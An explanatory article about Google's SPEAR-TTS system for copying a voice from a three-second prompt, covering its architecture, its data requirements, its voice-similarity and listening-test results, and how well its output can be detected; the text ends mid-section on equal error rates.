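# SPEAR-TTS: Google's 2023 voice-copying speech system and the decision not to release it

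## How SPEAR-TTS turns text into speech in a chosen voice

SPEAR-TTS, short for "speak, read and prompt", is a text-to-speech (TTS) system built by nine researchers at Google in France and Switzerland. Kharitonov, Vincent and colleagues (2023) first described it in a February preprint, *Speak, Read and Prompt*, and published a revised journal version that December. Given a sentence and a three-second recording of someone it has never encountered, the system reads the sentence aloud in a voice close to that person's. Google put audio samples online but did not release the checkpoints, the saved parameters that would let others run the models.

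SPEAR-TTS addressed a shortage of training data. A TTS system normally needs to learn from hundreds of hours of parallel data, which are speech recordings paired with their transcripts. In the journal version of their paper, Kharitonov and colleagues give this requirement as the reason high-quality TTS exists for only a few dozen languages. Audio-only data, or recordings without transcripts, are much easier to find because podcasts, radio and television produce them constantly. Even in English, the gap is about a hundredfold. LibriTTS, a large parallel collection, has 580 hours of speech, while LibriLight, a collection of audiobook recordings without transcripts, has about 60,000 hours from more than 7,000 readers.

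SPEAR-TTS learns mostly from audio-only data. It still needs some transcribed speech, but as little as 15 minutes from a single speaker is enough when combined with pretraining on audio alone and backtranslation (training a model in the reverse direction, speech to text, to make synthetic pairs of text and speech). The system can learn mostly from audio because of how it represents sound.

### Two kinds of token

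A written sentence takes a few dozen characters, while a recording of it typically holds hundreds of thousands of values. The same sentence can also be spoken correctly in many ways, by different speakers, in different moods and in different rooms. Borsos and Zeghidour (2022) described both difficulties in *AudioLM*, Google's announcement of an earlier system that continues a snippet of speech without using any text. AudioLM handles them by converting audio into tokens, code numbers from a fixed list, which a language model can predict one after another as it would predict words. It uses two sets of tokens, and SPEAR-TTS uses both with small changes.

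Semantic tokens are codes that capture mostly what is said and little about who says it. They come from w2v-BERT, a speech model that Chung, Zhang and colleagues designed to learn from recordings alone (*W2v-BERT*, 2021). Training hides random stretches of each recording and gives the model two tasks. One is to pick the correct code vector for a hidden moment from a set that also includes distractors from elsewhere in the same utterance. The other is to predict the hidden moment's code number from the surrounding speech. To do this well, the model has to learn a lot about which sounds follow which.

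To get tokens from the trained network, Kharitonov and colleagues take the vectors from its seventh layer and use k-means to group them into 512 clusters. They replace each vector with the number of its nearest cluster centre, which gives 25 numbers per second of speech. Choosing among 512 options takes 9 bits, so the stream runs at 225 bits per second. The system then deletes immediate repeats, so 7, 7, 7, 12 becomes 7, 12. This shortens the sequence but, as Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Recent Advances in Discrete Speech Tokens*, loses the record of how long each sound lasted. A later part of the system has to supply the timing again.

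These codes are still called "semantic", a label that Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe as "a severe misnomer" in *Rethinking Discrete Speech Representation Tokens for Accent Generation*, because such tokens carry primarily phonetic information and very little meaning. It is safer to think of them as a rough phonetic spelling learned by a machine.

Acoustic tokens are codes that capture the voice and the recording detail. They come from SoundStream (Zeghidour, Luebs and colleagues, 2021), a neural audio codec, which is a network that compresses and reconstructs audio. An encoder turns the waveform into a series of vectors, 50 per second in SPEAR-TTS. A quantizer replaces each vector with code numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the waveform from them. The codec is trained to make the rebuilt audio match the original. It is also trained against a second network, the discriminator, which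 learns to tell decoded audio from real audio.

The quantizer works in three levels. The first finds the closest match to the vector in a codebook of 1,024 entries and subtracts it. The second finds the closest match to the remainder in its own codebook, and the third does the same with what is left after that. The decoder receives the sum of the three matches, which approximates the original vector. Using levels keeps the codebooks small. Three choices among 1,024 entries come to 30 bits per vector. A single codebook with the same precision would need 2<sup>30</sup> entries, about a billion, while the three small ones need 3,072 in total. SPEAR-TTS places the three codes for each moment one after another in a single long sequence, which makes 150 acoustic tokens, or 1,500 bits, per second.

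### Evidence that the tokens divide the work

The design assumes that semantic tokens carry mainly the words and acoustic tokens mainly the voice. The best evidence is a direct test in *AudioLM*, by Borsos, Marinier and colleagues (2022). They took recordings from LibriSpeech, a standard collection of read English, kept only the semantic tokens, and used AudioLM to generate new acoustic tokens to go with them. The new audio largely preserved the words, as measured by the character error rate (CER), which is the number of character errors in a speech recogniser's transcript as a share of the characters in the intended text. The CER was 3.4% for the new audio, against 0.8% for the original recordings.

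These outputs mostly did not keep the original speaker's voice. Borsos and colleagues trained a classifier to tell 291 speakers apart, and it identified the original speaker in only 3.2% of the outputs, compared with 0.3% for random guessing. The SoundStream codec did not cause the loss, because the same classifier scored 100% on recordings that had only been encoded and decoded with it. In a further test, AudioLM also received the acoustic tokens of a three-second prompt and had to continue the speech. The classifier then identified the prompt's speaker in 92.6% of the continuations.

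Other measurements in the same work support this. When different people say near-identical sounds, such as "bit" and "bet", the error rate for telling them apart is 7.6% with semantic tokens and 28.7% with acoustic tokens. On an automatic score of how closely rebuilt audio resembles the original, where higher is better, semantic tokens reached 1.1 and acoustic tokens 3.3. Giving both kinds the same 6,000 bits per second barely narrowed the first gap (6.2% against 26.6%) and slightly widened the second (1.4 against 3.9). When Borsos and colleagues trained a model on acoustic tokens alone, it continued a prompt with the same voice and room acoustics, but what it said was often close to babble.

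The separation is imperfect. A score of 3.2% is roughly nine times chance, so the semantic tokens still contain a little information about the speaker, and Zhong and colleagues cite later work that found significant speaker information in similar codes. AudioLM also used slightly different settings, with 1,024 clusters and 12 codec levels, so the general pattern applies to SPEAR-TTS but the exact percentages do not.

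The evidence on intonation is less clear. The preprint says semantic tokens hold limited information about prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech. But when Borsos and colleagues listened informally to several outputs made from the same semantic tokens, they heard only slight differences in rhythm and intonation, and concluded that the tokens capture most of the prosody. If they are right, a voice prompt in SPEAR-TTS should transfer the sound of a person's voice more reliably than their way of phrasing a sentence.

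### Reading, then speaking

Kharitonov and colleagues treat TTS as two translation tasks in a row. The reading stage (S1) translates text into semantic tokens. The speaking stage (S2) translates them into acoustic tokens, which SoundStream's decoder turns into a waveform. Each stage is a Transformer, the standard network design behind language models.

Before the reading stage, a program converts the text into phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language. Its 47 symbols are 39 English phonemes plus the space and punctuation marks. Kharitonov and colleagues also tried a variant that takes ordinary spelling, since many languages have no such program. With phonemes as input, the reading stage has a comparatively easy task, because its input and output are both roughly phonetic spellings. Generating acoustic tokens directly from text would require a sequence at least six times as long, and the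 model would also have to determine how the voice, room and microphone sound.

Only the reading stage needs transcripts, because it has to learn which semantic tokens go with which text. The speaking stage can learn from any recording without a transcript, since w2v-BERT turns the recording into the input and SoundStream turns it into the correct output. Kharitonov and colleagues could therefore train the speaking stage on all 60,000 hours of LibriLight, while training the reading stage on only the parallel data they chose to give it.

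The two stages are trained separately, so the range of voices depends on the audio-only data. Even if the reading stage is trained only on one woman's transcribed speech, the speaking stage still draws on recordings of thousands of readers. Without guidance, the speaking stage picks a voice, a tempo and a recording quality at random, roughly in the proportions of its training data.

LibriLight also limits the sound quality, because its audio has 16,000 samples per second and 24,000 is preferable for many TTS applications. The preprint describes an optional model, trained on the smaller, cleaner LibriTTS dataset, that translates the acoustic tokens into those of a codec with the higher rate.

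Zhong and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that many of the leading systems for copying unseen voices still use this two-step layout, predicting semantic-type tokens first and acoustic tokens second.

### Prompting with a voice

To get a particular voice rather than a random one, the user gives SPEAR-TTS a voice prompt, a three-second recording of the voice to copy. AudioLM could already keep a speaker's voice while continuing a recording. Kharitonov and colleagues trained the speaking stage to carry the voice over to words unrelated to the recording.

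For each training example, the researchers cut two non-overlapping windows out of one recording and use one as the prompt and the other as the target. They compute semantic and acoustic tokens for both windows and join them in a fixed order: semantic tokens of the prompt, semantic tokens of the target, acoustic tokens of the prompt, acoustic tokens of the target. The model receives the first three segments and has to produce the fourth. Because both windows come from the same recording, the voice and room in the prompt nearly always match those in the target, and the model's predictions improve if it copies them.

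A separator token marks the boundaries between segments. The two windows were never adjacent in the original recording, and without a separator the model sometimes generated audible glitches at the join.

When the system is in use, the prompt can come from anyone, and the target's semantic tokens come from the reading stage instead of a recording. For a three-second prompt and a sentence that takes five seconds to say, the token counts before repeats are deleted are as follows.

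| Order | Segment | Tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt, semantic | 75 | w2v-BERT, from the recording |
| 2 | Target, semantic | 125 | Reading stage, from the text |
| 3 | Prompt, acoustic | 450 | SoundStream, from the recording |
| 4 | Target, acoustic | 750 | Speaking stage generates them |

The speaking stage starts from 650 tokens, plus separators, and generates 750 more one at a time, each based on all the tokens before it. SoundStream decodes those 750 tokens into 80,000 audio samples. In practice, the two semantic segments are shorter because repeated tokens have been removed. Their removal also means that the input doesn't fix the length at five seconds, so the speaking stage determines the pace as it generates the speech.

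The system doesn't need a transcript of the prompt, because it derives both prompt segments from the audio alone. It also needs no speaker label and no further training for the new voice. But it copies the recording conditions along with the voice, so a noisy prompt tends to produce noisy speech. Kharitonov and colleagues therefore suggest choosing clean prompts.

VALL-E, which Microsoft researchers had published a month earlier, also copies a voice from three seconds of speech, but it skips the semantic tokens and predicts acoustic tokens directly from phonemes (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023, *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*). Its codec, EnCodec, has eight levels and 75 moments per second. One model generates the first level token by token, and a second model fills in the other seven levels, each in a single parallel pass. For the five-second sentence,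 VALL-E needs 375 sequential steps and seven parallel passes, while SPEAR-TTS needs 750 sequential steps in its speaking stage alone.

This direct approach requires VALL-E to have transcripts of both the prompt and its training data. Its input joins the phonemes of the prompt to those of the new sentence, so someone must transcribe the prompt, which Kharitonov and colleagues note can be hard if the prompt is noisy. For training, Wang and colleagues used a speech recogniser to transcribe all 60,000 hours of LibriLight, and that recogniser had learned from 960 hours of transcribed speech. The need for transcripts is a modest obstacle for English but close to prohibitive for languages with no decent recogniser, which are the languages SPEAR-TTS was meant to help.

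Wang and colleagues argue that VALL-E has a lower word error rate than AudioLM and another speech-to-speech system because it uses phonemes, which line up closely with the text. But neither of those two systems takes text as input, so the comparison is weak evidence about SPEAR-TTS.

An experiment with VALL-E supports the basic idea that acoustic tokens carry the voice. When Wang and colleagues removed the acoustic prompt from the first of their two models, an automatic score of speaker similarity fell from 0.585 to 0.236, while the word error rate stayed at 5.9%.

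### Picking the output

Both stages of SPEAR-TTS assign probabilities to possible next tokens, and a decoding method uses these probabilities to choose the output. The reading stage, which aims to get the words right, uses beam search, keeping the ten most probable partial sequences at every step. A wider beam did not further reduce the character error rate (CER).

The speaking stage draws its tokens at random, because always choosing the most likely token tends to produce less natural and less varied speech. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The sampler raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results. At *T* = 0.75, a token that was four times as likely as another becomes about six times as likely. Kharitonov and colleagues tried values from 0.50 to 1.0 and kept 0.75, which gave the lowest CER on a validation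 set.

Random sampling makes the output vary in quality, so the system generates three versions of every utterance and keeps the best. It chooses using an automatic estimate of the mean opinion score (MOS), the average of human ratings of audio quality from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). The estimator doesn't need a clean reference recording. In the preprint's test, generating three versions instead of one raised the estimated MOS from 3.68 to 3.94 and lowered CER from 2.10% to 1.93%. With ten versions, the estimated MOS was 4.11 and CER was 1.90%.

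The rise in estimated quality is weak evidence of improvement, because Kharitonov and colleagues used the same estimator to choose the best version. They measured CER with a separate speech recogniser, so its drop is better evidence, though small. They generated three versions in all their experiments as a compromise between quality and the amount of computation. Their published results therefore describe the best of three attempts, and a single attempt would probably do slightly worse.

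## What "minimal supervision" means, and what it leaves out

The "minimal supervision" in the SPEAR-TTS paper's title refers to transcripts, which only the reading stage (S1) needs. Kharitonov and colleagues combined pretraining with backtranslation to reduce that need to 15 minutes of transcribed speech.

### How the reading stage learns

To begin training, Kharitonov and colleagues converted the LibriLight recordings into semantic tokens, deleted each token with a probability of 60%, and taught a model to restore the full sequence from what was left. The idea comes from BART, a method for pretraining text models on corrupted sentences. In early trials, random deletion worked better than swapping or masking tokens.

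The model is a T5-Large, a 24-layer Transformer with an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that generates the output one token at a time. After a million training updates, the encoder is good at processing semantic tokens and the decoder is good at producing them, but neither has been trained on text yet.

The next step was backtranslation. The researchers froze the encoder and fine-tuned the decoder on the small parallel dataset so that it produced text instead of semantic tokens. This gave them a speech recogniser, which they ran on 551 hours of LibriTTS recordings, ignoring the real transcripts, to create synthetic parallel data.

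For the reading stage, the researchers took a fresh copy of the pretrained model. This time they froze nearly all of the decoder, which could already produce semantic tokens, and retrained the lower layers of the encoder to take in text. They trained this copy on the synthetic pairs first, then on the real ones. In the second step they adjusted only the four lowest encoder layers, because a large model can easily memorise 15 minutes of speech.

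Starting with speech to text makes sense because it is the easier direction. A recording has more or less one correct transcript, but a sentence can be correctly read aloud in many ways. Backtranslation is also an established technique for translating between English and French, where both directions are about equally hard. Fifteen minutes of one person reading comes to about 2,000 words. That is very little data for learning the range of ways English can sound, but it goes further when each recording has more or less one correct transcript.

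The recogniser's mistakes also affect the less harmful side of the synthetic pairs, the text that the reading stage takes as input. The semantic tokens it learns to output come from real speech. Kharitonov and colleagues think the frozen decoder also helps it cope with the noise.

### Error rates from 24 hours down to 15 minutes

To test the recipe, Kharitonov and colleagues took random subsets of LJSpeech, a 24-hour collection of transcribed speech from a single reader. The smallest subset was 15 minutes long. Each version of the system then generated speech from the text of 2,007 short LibriSpeech utterances, and Google's in-house speech recogniser transcribed the results. The recogniser's character error rate (CER) on the real recordings was 0.98%, so a synthetic voice was unlikely to score much lower.

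The baseline was FastSpeech2-LR, a version of the FastSpeech 2 system that Aidan Pine and colleagues adapted in 2022 for small datasets. It explicitly predicts the length, pitch and loudness of each sound, and a separate network turns its output into a waveform. The table gives the CER in percent.

| System and training | 24 h | 3 h | 1 h | 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPEAR-TTS, from scratch | 3.67 | 20.1 | Unintelligible | Unintelligible |
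| SPEAR-TTS, pretraining only | 2.38 | 3.07 | 5.51 | Unintelligible |
| SPEAR-TTS, backtranslation, reading stage from scratch | 2.26 | 2.21 | 2.23 | 2.88 |
| SPEAR-TTS, backtranslation and pretrained reading stage | 2.06 | 2.01 | 2.16 | 2.21 |
| FastSpeech2-LR | 1.99 | 2.52 | 2.74 | 4.90 |

With the full recipe, cutting the transcripts by a factor of 96 raises the CER by only 0.15 points, close to the margin of error on each figure (±0.12 points). Most of the benefit comes from backtranslation. But the backtranslation row also depends on pretraining, because the recogniser that produced the synthetic transcripts started from the pretrained model. The table has no row for backtranslation without any pretraining, and a recogniser trained from scratch on 15 minutes of transcribed speech would probably be poor.

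In the most convincing comparison, which appears in the preprint, Kharitonov and colleagues also trained the reading stage from scratch on the real transcripts of the same 551 hours of LibriTTS, and got a CER of 2.04%. Replacing those transcripts with 15 minutes of LJSpeech and machine-written text therefore raised the CER by less than 0.2 percentage points. The claim about transcripts holds up very well, at least for English audiobooks.

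The comparison with FastSpeech2-LR is harder to interpret because that system trained on the LJSpeech subsets without the very large audio-only collection used for SPEAR-TTS. The two are level at 24 hours, and the wide gap at 15 minutes is probably due more to the extra audio than to better use of the same data. The preprint's conclusion also compares a CER of 1.92% for SPEAR-TTS at 15 minutes with the baseline's 1.99% at 24 hours. But the 1.92% comes from a test with voice prompts, which Kharitonov and colleagues suspect helped by being cleaner than typical training audio. Without prompts, the CER is the 2.21% in the table.

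### What else the system needed

The figure of 15 minutes of transcribed speech counts only training data. The researchers set aside another 300 transcribed LJSpeech utterances, about 30 minutes, for development, and used validation accuracy to choose the dropout rate, the number of layers to retrain and the final checkpoint. They also used the LJSpeech validation set to choose the sampling temperature of the speaking stage (S2). This doesn't undermine the result, but someone with only 15 minutes of transcribed speech in total would have less guidance in making those choices.

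The audio is a much larger omission. SPEAR-TTS used the 60,000 hours of LibriLight to train the networks behind both kinds of token, to fit the 512 clusters, to pretrain the reading stage and to train the speaking stage. Kharitonov and colleagues tested how far they could reduce the last of these:

| Audio for the speaking stage | CER |
|---|---|
| 60,000 hours | 1.99% |
| 30,000 hours | 1.99% |
| 12,000 hours | 2.36% |
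| 6,000 hours | 2.92% |

Half the audio was clearly enough. From these figures, the researchers estimate that the speaking stage needs "a few thousands hours". That looks a little optimistic, since the smallest amount they tried was 6,000 hours and the CER had already risen by almost half. The experiment also cut only the speaking stage's audio, leaving the pretraining and the token networks with all of theirs. The reading stage in this test had learned from the real LibriTTS transcripts instead of 15 minutes of LJSpeech. The paper therefore doesn't show what happens when transcripts and audio are scarce at the same time, which is normal for a language with little data.

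The audio was also unusually well matched to the task. LibriLight consists of English audiobooks, and LibriTTS, the source of the synthetic pairs, derives from LibriSpeech, which supplied the test sentences. Kharitonov and colleagues made sure that no test recording appeared in the training data, but they trained and tested the system on the same kind of careful reading. Radio and podcasts, the sources they have in mind for other languages, are messier.

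The headline figure depends on a pronunciation tool as well. The program that converts English spelling to phonemes embodies a good deal of knowledge that the reading stage would otherwise have to pick up from transcripts. The preprint, though not the journal version, reports what happens without it:

| Transcribed speech | CER with phonemes | CER with letters |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 2.06% | 1.79% |
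| 12 hours | 2.03% | 1.79% |
| 3 hours | 2.01% | 2.13% |
| 1 hour | 2.16% | 2.46% |
| 30 minutes | 2.20% | 2.71% |
| 15 minutes | 2.21% | 3.45% |

With 12 hours or more of transcribed speech, plain letters give better results than phonemes. With only 15 minutes, they raise the CER by more than half, to 3.45%, though this is still better than the 4.90% FastSpeech2-LR scored with phonemes. A tool that converts text to phonemes therefore matters most when transcribed speech is scarce, but languages with little transcribed speech are also the least likely to have such a tool. Using letters would probably do less harm in a language with more regular spelling than English.

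The term "minimal supervision" also leaves out the computing required. Pretraining the reading stage took the equivalent of about 100 days on a single TPU v4, one of Google's AI chips. The next most compute-intensive step, fine-tuning on the synthetic pairs, took 20 hours. Kharitonov and colleagues point out that one pretrained model can be used for several tasks, so the pretraining doesn't have to be repeated for each. But this model learned from English tokens, and a team working on another language might have to repeat much of the pretraining.

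### Languages other than English

This matters because the work was meant to help languages with little data. Kharitonov and colleagues hoped it would open TTS to communities "currently excluded" because of the languages and dialects they speak. They acknowledge that they tested only English. Where audio is scarce, they suggest borrowing it from phonetically similar languages, an approach that had worked for other speech models. They also ask whether their tokens would suit tonal languages at all, or would need a far larger set of codes.

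In tonal languages such as Mandarin and Yorùbá, pitch can distinguish one word from another. Osakuade and King (2024), in *Do Discrete Self-Supervised Representations of Speech Capture Tone Distinctions?*, found that clustering speech vectors into discrete codes lost substantial tone information in both languages. Their *Lexical Tone is Hard to Quantize* (2026) used 500 k-means clusters, close to the 512 in SPEAR-TTS. They trained small classifiers to identify vowels and their tones, first from the original vectors and then from the cluster centres that replaced them. The scores below are F1 scores, a measure of classification accuracy on which 1 is perfect.

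| Language | Vowel, original vectors | Vowel, clustered | Tone, original vectors | Tone, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Yorùbá | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

Clustering preserves the vowels but loses much of the tone. Osakuade and King say this happens because the vectors for two different vowels are further apart than those for two tones on the same vowel, so the clusters form around the vowels. K-means also treats each moment separately, while a tone is a level or movement of pitch that listeners judge in context.

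More codes help, but slowly. Going from 1,000 clusters to 5,000 raised the Mandarin tone score from 0.80 to 0.87, and even 10,000 did not match the original vectors. Clustering in two rounds improved scores without adding codes. Osakuade and King grouped the averaged vectors of whole vowels into 50 clusters, subtracted the matching cluster centre from each original vector, and sorted the remainders into 450 more. With the same total of 500 codes, tone scores rose to 0.79 in Mandarin and 0.83 in Yorùbá. But the method requires knowing where each vowel begins and ends, which they found by aligning the audio with transcripts.

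They measured what the codes contain without synthesising speech, and they used different speech models from the one in SPEAR-TTS. But their findings could still be a problem for a system of this design, because the speaking stage receives the words only through the semantic tokens. If the tokens don't capture the tone clearly, this stage has to infer it from context, and a mistake can produce a different word.

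A different Google team has shown that 15 minutes of transcripts can work well in languages other than English. In *Extending Multilingual Speech Synthesis to 100+ Languages without Transcribed Data*, Saeki, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a system with about 15 minutes of transcribed speech in each of 50 languages. The average character error rate (CER) was 7.33%, compared with 6.55% for real recordings, and the gap was one percentage point or less in 30 of the languages. Part of their method resembles backtranslation, in that it uses a speech recogniser to produce transcripts for untranscribed speech.

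The small number again depends on a lot of other data. Saeki and colleagues started from a speech model trained on 20 million hours of YouTube audio, and their system also learned from at least ten hours of transcribed speech in each of 52 other languages. It predicts continuous vectors, so its success is little evidence of whether SPEAR-TTS's discrete tokens would transfer. Tonal languages, including Lao, were among those where its CER was more than ten points worse than for real speech. Clustering can't have caused that gap, so it is probably not the only obstacle tonal languages face.

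More recent work has used parts of the SPEAR-TTS approach. *Speechless* (2025) describes a model for low-resource languages that translates text into semantic tokens, much as the reading stage does, but uses them to train language models rather than turning them into sound. NVIDIA's *Align2Speak* (2025) fine-tunes a multilingual TTS model on a little parallel data, then improves it using text without recordings. A speech recogniser helps score the output, since recognisers are often easier to obtain than TTS systems.

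Adapting an existing model can still take hours of transcribed speech. *SEAM* (Othman, Mohammad and colleagues, 2026) adapted a ready-made TTS model to three languages, using a method that gives unfamiliar text symbols sensible starting values. With five hours of parallel data, its best character error rates were 4.99% in Kazakh, 14.88% in Russian and 17.86% in French. These figures can't be used to rank the system against Google's, because the recognisers and test sentences differ, but they suggest that needing only 15 minutes is very far from routine.

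Guzmán, Beyene and colleagues (2026), in *OpenBibleTTS*, object to studies that simulate a low-resource language by using a small subset of data from a well-resourced one. Such subsets lack the variable spelling, patchy coverage of sounds and badly aligned transcripts found in real low-resource data. The researchers cite other studies as examples, but the LJSpeech subsets are exactly this kind of data.

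Their own test covered 37 underrepresented languages and five TTS systems, none of them built like SPEAR-TTS. The lowest average word error rate, 16.95%, came from small models trained separately for each language with EveryVoice, a toolkit by Pine and colleagues. EveryVoice uses a modified FastSpeech 2, so it is related to the baseline that SPEAR-TTS had beaten. Google's Gemini-TTS averaged 26.86%. Its error rate was 3.88% in the African languages it officially supports and 40.59% in those it doesn't. EveryVoice's advantage was in word accuracy, and listeners still rated Gemini-TTS highest in six of the ten languages they judged.

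The Bible recordings used in that test gave Guzmán and colleagues between 63 and 129 hours of transcribed speech per language, at least 250 times what SPEAR-TTS needs. For a language like Ewe or Gamo, the thousands of hours of additional audio that SPEAR-TTS also needs could well be harder to find than the transcripts.

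## How closely it copies a voice, and how well the copy can be detected

Kharitonov and colleagues tested whether SPEAR-TTS copies the voice in a prompt, using 40 LibriSpeech readers who were not in either stage's training data. They picked five random three-second prompts per reader, had the system speak sentences from the same dataset in that voice, and repeated each synthesis five times. The reading stage (S1) was the version trained on 15 minutes of transcribed speech.

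### Matching the speaker

A classifier predicted the speaker of each prompt and each output. The two predictions matched 92.4% of the time, and the right speaker was among the classifier's top three candidates 98.1% of the time. The character error rate (CER) was 1.92%, so copying an unfamiliar voice did not garble the words.

The voice also stayed stable from one attempt to the next. Kharitonov and colleagues measured the entropy, or unpredictability, of the classifier's labels at 0.41 bits, about what a 92-to-8 split between two speakers would give. Without a prompt, the output ranged over many voices even when all the transcribed speech came from one person (6.11 bits, compared with 6.28 bits with 247 people).

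Borsos and colleagues used the same classifier on AudioLM. It can identify 291 speakers, including the 40 in this test, and it always has to choose one of them. A copy therefore counts as a success if it is closer to the right person's voice than to the other 290, which is much easier than fooling that person's family. Still, 92.4% is so far above chance that the system is clearly capturing something specific to each speaker.

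The classifier may be matching speakers partly by their room and microphone, which SPEAR-TTS copies along with the voice. The classifier was trained on audiobook recordings, and each volunteer probably used the same equipment throughout, so the test can't separate the voice from the recording conditions.

Kharitonov and colleagues also used a measure that doesn't depend on a fixed list of people. A speaker verification model turns each recording into a vector, and the cosine similarity of two vectors measures how close their directions are, with 1 meaning identical. SPEAR-TTS scored 0.56, slightly below VALL-E's 0.58 and far above the 0.34 of YourTTS, an earlier voice-copying system. The three scores are comparable because the researchers took the other two from the VALL-E paper and used the same verification model.

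The SPEAR-TTS paper says the system used 240,000 times less parallel data than VALL-E. That is the correct ratio of 60,000 hours to 15 minutes, but it counts only transcribed audio, and both systems learned from the same 60,000 hours of LibriLight recordings. The conclusion of the journal version shortens the claim to "240,000× less data", which is wrong if taken literally. Even for transcripts, the ratio favours SPEAR-TTS, because a recogniser trained on 960 hours of transcribed speech produced VALL-E's transcripts, and 960 hours is 3,840 times what SPEAR-TTS used.

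A similarity of 0.56 is not enough to tell whether a copy would get past a bank's voice login. Kharitonov and colleagues name bypassing biometric identification as a risk but did not test it. Hong, Jiang and colleagues tested it with newer tools in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026). They trained three open-source cloning systems on 20 minutes of speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers, then ran the clones through a verification model whose threshold they had set for a false acceptance rate of 0.01%. The model accepted between 43.1% and 82.7% of the clones, depending on the cloning system.

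The average similarity of those clones ran from 0.558 to 0.679. These scores are not directly comparable with SPEAR-TTS's, which would fall at the bottom of that range, because they come from a different verification model and 20 minutes is 400 times as much speech as a three-second prompt. They do show that a copy can pass a strict check without being perfect.

### What listeners thought

In the main listening test, SPEAR-TTS got a mean opinion score (MOS) of 4.96 out of 5, and real speech got 4.92. Kharitonov and colleagues took 20 sentences, totaling 133 seconds, from an audiobook chapter about ancient Egypt that the LJSpeech reader had recorded in 2022, after the training datasets came out. They prompted SPEAR-TTS with that reader's voice and had 20 people rate each clip. FastSpeech2-LR, the baseline for small datasets, scored 1.72 after training on 15 minutes of transcribed speech and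 2.11 after training on 24 hours.

Each system received 400 ratings, but these covered only 20 sentences in one voice. The margins of error (±0.02 for SPEAR-TTS and ±0.04 for real speech) overlap, so the result is a tie and does not show that the synthetic speech is better than real speech. Both scores are also near the top of the scale, which leaves little room for a difference to appear.

Before starting, the raters listened to examples of each grade, which included clean speech, speech that SoundStream had compressed and rebuilt, and speech made from partly corrupted SoundStream tokens. These examples probably led them to listen mainly for audible damage, so a clip could earn a 5 for being clean even if its phrasing was a little off. Nobody asked the raters whether the voice resembled the person in the prompt, so the scores don't measure how closely the system copies a voice.

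A smaller test compared SPEAR-TTS with VALL-E, which Microsoft had not released. Kharitonov and colleagues took 24 clips from VALL-E's demo page, made from eight texts and three voice prompts, and generated SPEAR-TTS versions from the same texts and prompts. SPEAR-TTS scored 4.75 (±0.06) and VALL-E 3.35 (±0.12).

The 1.4-point gap is far too large to be due to chance, and developers usually put good examples on a demo page, which should have helped VALL-E. But SPEAR-TTS also had advantages, since each of its clips was the best of three attempts and the raters' grading examples came from its own codec. The test is good evidence that SPEAR-TTS sounded cleaner on these 24 clips, but with only three voices, it is weak evidence of how the systems would compare across accents, noisy prompts or long passages. SPEAR-TTS's cleaner sound also did not make it a closer copy of the voice, as VALL-E scored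 marginally higher on similarity.

Neither test asked people to tell real speech from synthetic, but Borsos and colleagues had run such a test on AudioLM. Ten raters judged 100 ten-second clips, half real and half with a synthetic continuation after the first three seconds. They were right 51.2% of the time, which is not significantly different from guessing. SPEAR-TTS is built from much the same parts, so people would probably have had similar trouble with it.

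### A detector trained on a different system

Software was much better than people at detecting AudioLM's speech. Borsos and colleagues trained a small convolutional network, with the same architecture as their speaker classifier, to label speech as real or synthetic. It classifies one second of sound at a time and averages the results over the clip. On a test set with equal numbers of real and synthetic clips, it was right 98.6% of the time.

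The AudioLM researchers first passed the real speech through the SoundStream codec, which made the test harder but more informative. All of AudioLM's output comes out of that codec, which leaves faint traces. A network that compares this output with untouched recordings can simply learn to spot the traces, and when the researchers tried this, accuracy quickly reached 100%. Kharitonov and colleagues kept the precaution on the grounds that a detector relying on superficial coding artefacts would be easier to bypass. Such a detector would also be prone to flag genuine speech that someone had sent through a neural codec.

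Kharitonov and colleagues then used this detector on SPEAR-TTS without retraining it. For each recording in a LibriSpeech development set, they made one clip by having SPEAR-TTS read the transcript and another by passing the real recording through the codec. Accuracy fell from 98.6% to 82.5%.

That is a big fall, given that AudioLM and SPEAR-TTS use the same kinds of token, the same type of codec and the same 60,000 hours of training audio. One possible cause is that SPEAR-TTS uses three codec levels and AudioLM uses twelve, so both the real and synthetic clips may have been rougher than the audio used to train the detector. The researchers expected that training the detector on SPEAR-TTS output would improve the result. They are very likely right, given how well the method worked on AudioLM, but they did not report trying it.

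### Is 82.5% reliable?

Kharitonov and colleagues write that SPEAR-TTS speech "can be reliably detected" and present the detector as an initial safeguard. How reliable a detector with 82.5% accuracy is in practice depends on how common synthetic speech is among the clips being checked. Half the clips in their test were synthetic, but the share would be much lower in most real collections of audio.

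Suppose that 100 of 10,000 clips are synthetic. The researchers don't report separate error rates for real and synthetic clips, so assume the two rates are equal.

| | At 82.5% accuracy | At 98.6% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic clips caught, out of 100 | 83 | 99 |
| Real clips falsely flagged, out of 9,900 | 1,733 | 139 |
| Share of flags that are right | 4.5% | 42% |

At 82.5% accuracy, more than 95 of every 100 recordings the detector flagged would be of real people speaking. Even at 98.6% accuracy, most flagged recordings would be real.

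These results could be very different depending on how the errors were split between real and synthetic clips, which isn't reported. If all the errors were on synthetic clips, an accuracy of 82.5% in a balanced test would mean catching 65 of the 100 fakes with no false alarms, which would be useful. If they were all on real clips, the detector would catch every fake but also flag 3,465 real recordings. A developer can move a detector some way between these extremes by changing its threshold, but the published figure doesn't show what trade-offs were available.

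The detector is more useful when there is already reason to suspect a clip. If a clip is as likely to be fake as real, a flag raises the probability that it is fake to 82.5%, under the same assumption. That makes the flag useful evidence, but not enough to settle the question by itself. The word "reliably" is too strong for screening large amounts of audio.

### Detectors and unfamiliar fakes

Researchers usually report detection results as an equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where the share of synthetic clips a detector misses equals the share of real clips it wrongly flags. A lower EER is better, and guessing gives 50%. The worked example in effect uses an EER of 17.5% for the AudioLM detector on SPEAR-TTS.

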